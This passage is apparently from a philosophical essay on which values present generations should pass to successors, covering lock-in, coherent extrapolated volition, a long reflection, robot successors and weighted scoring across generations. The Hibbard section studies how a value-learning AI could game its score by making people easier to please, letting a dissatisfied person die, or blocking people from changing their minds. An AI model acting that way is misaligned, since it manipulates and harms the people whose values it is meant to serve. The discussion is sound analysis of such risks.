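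| Many outlooks and a fair way to revise them | Nobody has to find the right answer first | People disagree about what is fair | It continues under shared rules |
| General capacities for valuing | Successors can adapt to conditions that we cannot foresee | They could come to value anything | It continues without any set direction |

### Fixing present values

Value lock-in happens when one set of values becomes so firmly established that later generations cannot revise it. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) lists decisions that might have this effect, including whether to create a permanent world government, how the law should treat digital minds, and how to divide resources in space.

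The case for deliberately locking in values is that they may otherwise disappear through drift or competition, even if nobody finds fault with them. Someone who is certain that torture is wrong may see no reason to let her descendants reconsider.

A measure that prevents extinction can still lower the expected value of the future. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a world in which terrorists could soon have weapons able to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also lock in a more authoritarian and less diverse society, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at all times. If a free future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. The government would be worth having only if it removed a risk greater than 5 per cent.

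That calculation assumes we can recognise what we would lose through lock-in. A slave-owning society that locked in its values would have thought it was losing nothing. Most of its leading citizens were as confident in their values as we are in ours, and they could not have listed their worst mistakes. Ours might concern how we treat the animals we eat or the minds we will soon run on computers. If so, locking in present values would make the mistake permanent and might spread it over a much larger population.

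If Hanson is right that values mostly drift, later generations may be no wiser than we are, and locking in current values may prevent little improvement. Leaving values open to change can also do permanent damage, since a population that lost its dislike of repetition might never want it back. These are good reasons to protect a few things very firmly, such as a ban on torture, but much weaker reasons to protect everything people believe this century, including many views they hold with little confidence.

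### What humanity would want on reflection

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI could avoid making our mistakes permanent by acting on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. Yudkowsky also wanted it to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

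The proposal resembles David Lewis's theory of value, applied to humanity as a whole. It has a great advantage over lock-in, because slave owners who used it would not necessarily have preserved slavery. If their defence of slavery depended on false beliefs about the people they enslaved, the AI would work out what the owners would want without those beliefs. It would also count the slaves' wishes. And rival groups would have less reason to fight over who built the AI, since each would expect the same result regardless.

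C. S. Lewis would probably not have been satisfied. Carlsmith observes that Yudkowsky's programmers resemble the Conditioners, and that the procedure still gives the present generation control over everyone later through its preferences. The programmers also have to decide how much extra knowledge to assume people have, which of their wishes about themselves count, and how much agreement is enough. Different choices might produce quite different futures.

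A deeper problem is that people might disagree even after ideal reflection. Suppose half of humanity wanted successors who never suffered, while the other half thought a life without suffering would be shallow. Both halves might oppose torture, so the AI would prevent it. But the AI would have no instructions about grief or disappointment, so whether successors felt them would depend on something else.

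Some people expect reflection to remove most such disagreements. *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses Bostrom's suggestion that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best one possible, and compares this to a planet pulling in objects that come close enough. The article's main counterexample is an immortal dictator, who might discover what is good and not care, or might refuse to investigate if he suspected that the discovery would change his aims.

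Someone who owned a galaxy might spend nearly all of it on her moral ideals, even if she cared about them only slightly, because a tenth house would add little to her comfort. But *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that those ideals could be mistaken, and she might fill the galaxy with temples to her favourite god. Some selfish wishes are also hard to satisfy. A collector may always want more, and if many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all.

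People might still agree after ideal reflection. The dictator is a problem mainly because he avoids such reflection, and Yudkowsky's AI would not let him avoid it. But nobody has carried out the procedure, so we have little evidence that it would produce enough agreement to guide a civilisation. The procedure would also replace centuries of moral change with a prediction of where that change would lead. If the prediction were wrong, people might have no way of finding out, because they would never have had the arguments themselves.

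### Many outlooks and a fair procedure

People could instead have those arguments before doing anything permanent. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord call this a "long reflection". Humanity would first make itself reasonably safe from extinction, then spend as long as it needed, perhaps centuries, considering what kind of future to create. Successors would inherit many outlooks and a way of choosing between them.

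*Beyond Existential Risk* suggests practical steps in this direction. Governments could temporarily ban space settlement, write treaties on digital minds that lapse unless later governments renew them, and prevent any one country or company from controlling the most advanced AI. Each step would leave later people able to reverse a decision, and none requires knowing yet which values are best.

If people never agreed, they could divide their resources. Suppose ten groups with different values each received a tenth of the galaxy. Someone who added up the good in it might be indifferent between a guaranteed tenth for her own group and a one-in-ten chance of controlling everything. But someone who thought a flourishing civilisation in one region was nearly as good as ten such civilisations would much prefer the guaranteed tenth. The groups could also trade. One that loved wilderness might exchange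 a planet full of factories for several empty ones, and both sides would gain.

But if one of the ten groups kept slaves, freedom in the rest of the galaxy would not help those slaves. To protect them, the groups would need to ban slavery everywhere and enforce the ban against people who rejected it. The procedure also needs rules about who may speak and vote. Eighteenth-century parliaments counted votes but excluded most of the people their laws affected. A fair procedure therefore has to begin with some values that are impossible, or at least very hard, to revise, though it needs far fewer of them than full lock-in does.

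The procedure would also take time, and rivals might refuse to wait. Handing humanity's future over to a benevolent AI would be quicker. Teslo quotes Scott Alexander's view that if people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. She asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, and what role the consent of most of humanity would play. The question of consent would remain even if the AI were perfectly benevolent, because its authority would come from the few people who gave it the instruction, though they could ask everyone else first.

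### Passing on only the capacity to value

The smallest inheritance would be whatever a being needs to value anything, such as memory, imagination, reasoning, and some ability to care. Successors would work out the rest themselves. This could suit a world whose conditions we cannot predict, and it would avoid imposing our tastes on beings who might have no use for them.

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, come close to this idea. They imagine that climate change or an incurable virus is slowly making Earth uninhabitable, and that people respond by building humanoid robots to succeed them. Their model is Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans to have a robot take the place of her dying daughter. Some of the robots would imitate particular people, using a large collection of those people's memories stored as stories, images and sounds. Others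 would have an average human psychology with some added traits. An algorithm would select these traits, because people would probably never agree on which to include.

Lavazza and Vilaça expect the selected traits to include rationality, an aversion to harming others, and a tendency to appreciate what humans appreciate. Only rationality is a general capacity, and the other two already include a good deal of human morality and taste. Including them makes sense because a mind that could reason and care, but had no aversion to harm, might come to care about dominating others. A mind also needs some values before it can choose others, as Hughes's menu of moral dispositions showed. C. S. Lewis similarly thought that only people brought up within a morality could improve it.

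Using the algorithm would still require people to choose values. Lavazza and Vilaça hope that it would be more neutral than a committee, but they suggest training it to favour helpful and non-violent behaviour, and someone has to decide what counts as helpful or non-violent. They admit that training data can contain prejudices, and add that people could vote to rely on the algorithm. A vote would give its choices some legitimacy without making them neutral.

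The philosopher Walter Glannon questioned whether beings with no freedom to do wrong would really be superior to fallible humans. He also doubted that machine learning could guarantee much better successors, since it would rely on human concepts. In *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça agree that there is no guarantee. They say the robots would need enough freedom to cope with a changing environment, so nobody could predict how their society would develop. The robots might start out less selfish and aggressive than we are and become more so later.

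In *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), the philosopher Erler suggests that people facing extinction should put their effort into preventing it. Lavazza and Vilaça think the robots would probably not be conscious at first, and Erler doubts that unconscious robots would be worth much. He asks how many of us would want extra years of life as something like a sleepwalker, even if we became brilliant pianists during them. Similarly, a world of unconscious machines might make endless progress in science and chess with nobody there to appreciate it.

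Lavazza and Vilaça reply in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024) that people can try to prevent extinction and still insure against it. They also hope the robots could create new conscious life. In their original article, they suggest that the robots might restart life from chemicals or speed up the evolution of simple organisms towards something like humans. This answers part of Erler's objection, since unconscious robots could be worth building for the sake of the conscious beings they might produce. But those beings would need values too, and the robots would have to provide those values when no humans were left to object. The robots would then have the power Lewis feared, so what they had inherited from us besides intelligence would matter a great deal.

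### Letting the values and the membership change

Makers could also build in regular revision of a successor's values. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes an AI that learns a model of every living person. It lets each modelled person explore possible futures and score them from 0 to 1, then acts to bring about futures with a high average score, giving extra weight to improvements for the least satisfied. Hibbard wants the AI to relearn people's values regularly, because he thinks it would be a catastrophe if machines ran the world by values that people had outgrown. The people whose values it already counts would decide by consensus who else to include, so they could admit posthumans.

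Some of Hibbard's details guard against cheating. The AI uses the scores people would give now, because otherwise it could succeed by making future people easier to please. It also continues to count people it predicts will die, giving them a score of zero. Suppose three people score a future at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, for an average of 0.6 if we ignore the extra weighting. If the third person died and was no longer counted, the average would rise to 0.85, so the AI would have a reason to let him die. If he counts as zero, the average falls to about 0.57.

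The rule for admitting new members is less secure. If counting slaves had required a consensus among slave owners, a single owner could have blocked it. A lower threshold would make exclusion harder, but it could let a small majority admit a billion copies of one upload, who would then outvote everyone else. If the values were revised regularly, an AI that foresaw the revisions might try to stop people from changing their minds, because a future run by their later values would usually look worse by their current ones.

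AI developers now combine several of these answers. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec, as reorganised in October 2026, requires models to serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight.

### Weighing our values against theirs

People who care about both their own values and their successors' need some way to compare them. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* that someone whose values will change should score each option by the values of her past, present and future selves, then take a weighted average. We can apply the same method to generations, leaving out past ones for simplicity.

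Suppose that fixing present values scores 8 by our standards and 3 by our successors', while leaving them open scores 5 by ours and 9 by theirs. Let *w* be the weight we give to our own scores, so that theirs get 1 − *w*:

- Fixing scores 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 5*w*.
- Leaving values open scores 5*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 4*w*.

Fixing values scores higher than leaving them open only if 3 + 5*w* is greater than 9 − 4*w*, which means that *w* must exceed two thirds. With equal weights, leaving them open scores higher, at 7 to 5.5. The method assumes that our 8 and their 9 are on the same scale, which is hard to establish even for two people who can talk to each other.

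A more serious difficulty is that the choice determines which successors there will be. The scores of 3 and 9 came from successors who had grown up with open values. If we fixed our values, those successors would never exist. The ones who did exist would share our values, so they would presumably give fixing an 8 and openness a 5, as we do. The result depends on whom we count:

| Successors we count | Fixing wins if our own weight is |
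|---|---|
| Those who would exist if we left values open | more than two thirds |
| Both possible populations, equally | more than one third |
| Whichever population each option would produce | more than one quarter |
| Those who would exist if we fixed our values | anything at all |

Counting the opinions of whichever population each option would produce rewards makers for creating successors who are easy to please. An option that produced beings who gave every possible world a 10 would do very well, however dreadful the world was. This rule may seem the most natural because it considers only people who would exist. Counting people who will never exist avoids that incentive, but it is hard to say why their opinions should matter, or which of countless possible populations to include.

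Hibbard's rule of relying on people who exist now would remove the temptation to create contented successors. It would also raise our weight to 1, so fixing values would win by 8 to 5. That result is less selfish than it looks, because present people's scores can include their concern for those who come later. Someone who would be ashamed to bind her grandchildren to her mistakes might give fixing values only a 4. If most people felt the same way, leaving values open would win without counting the successors' scores.
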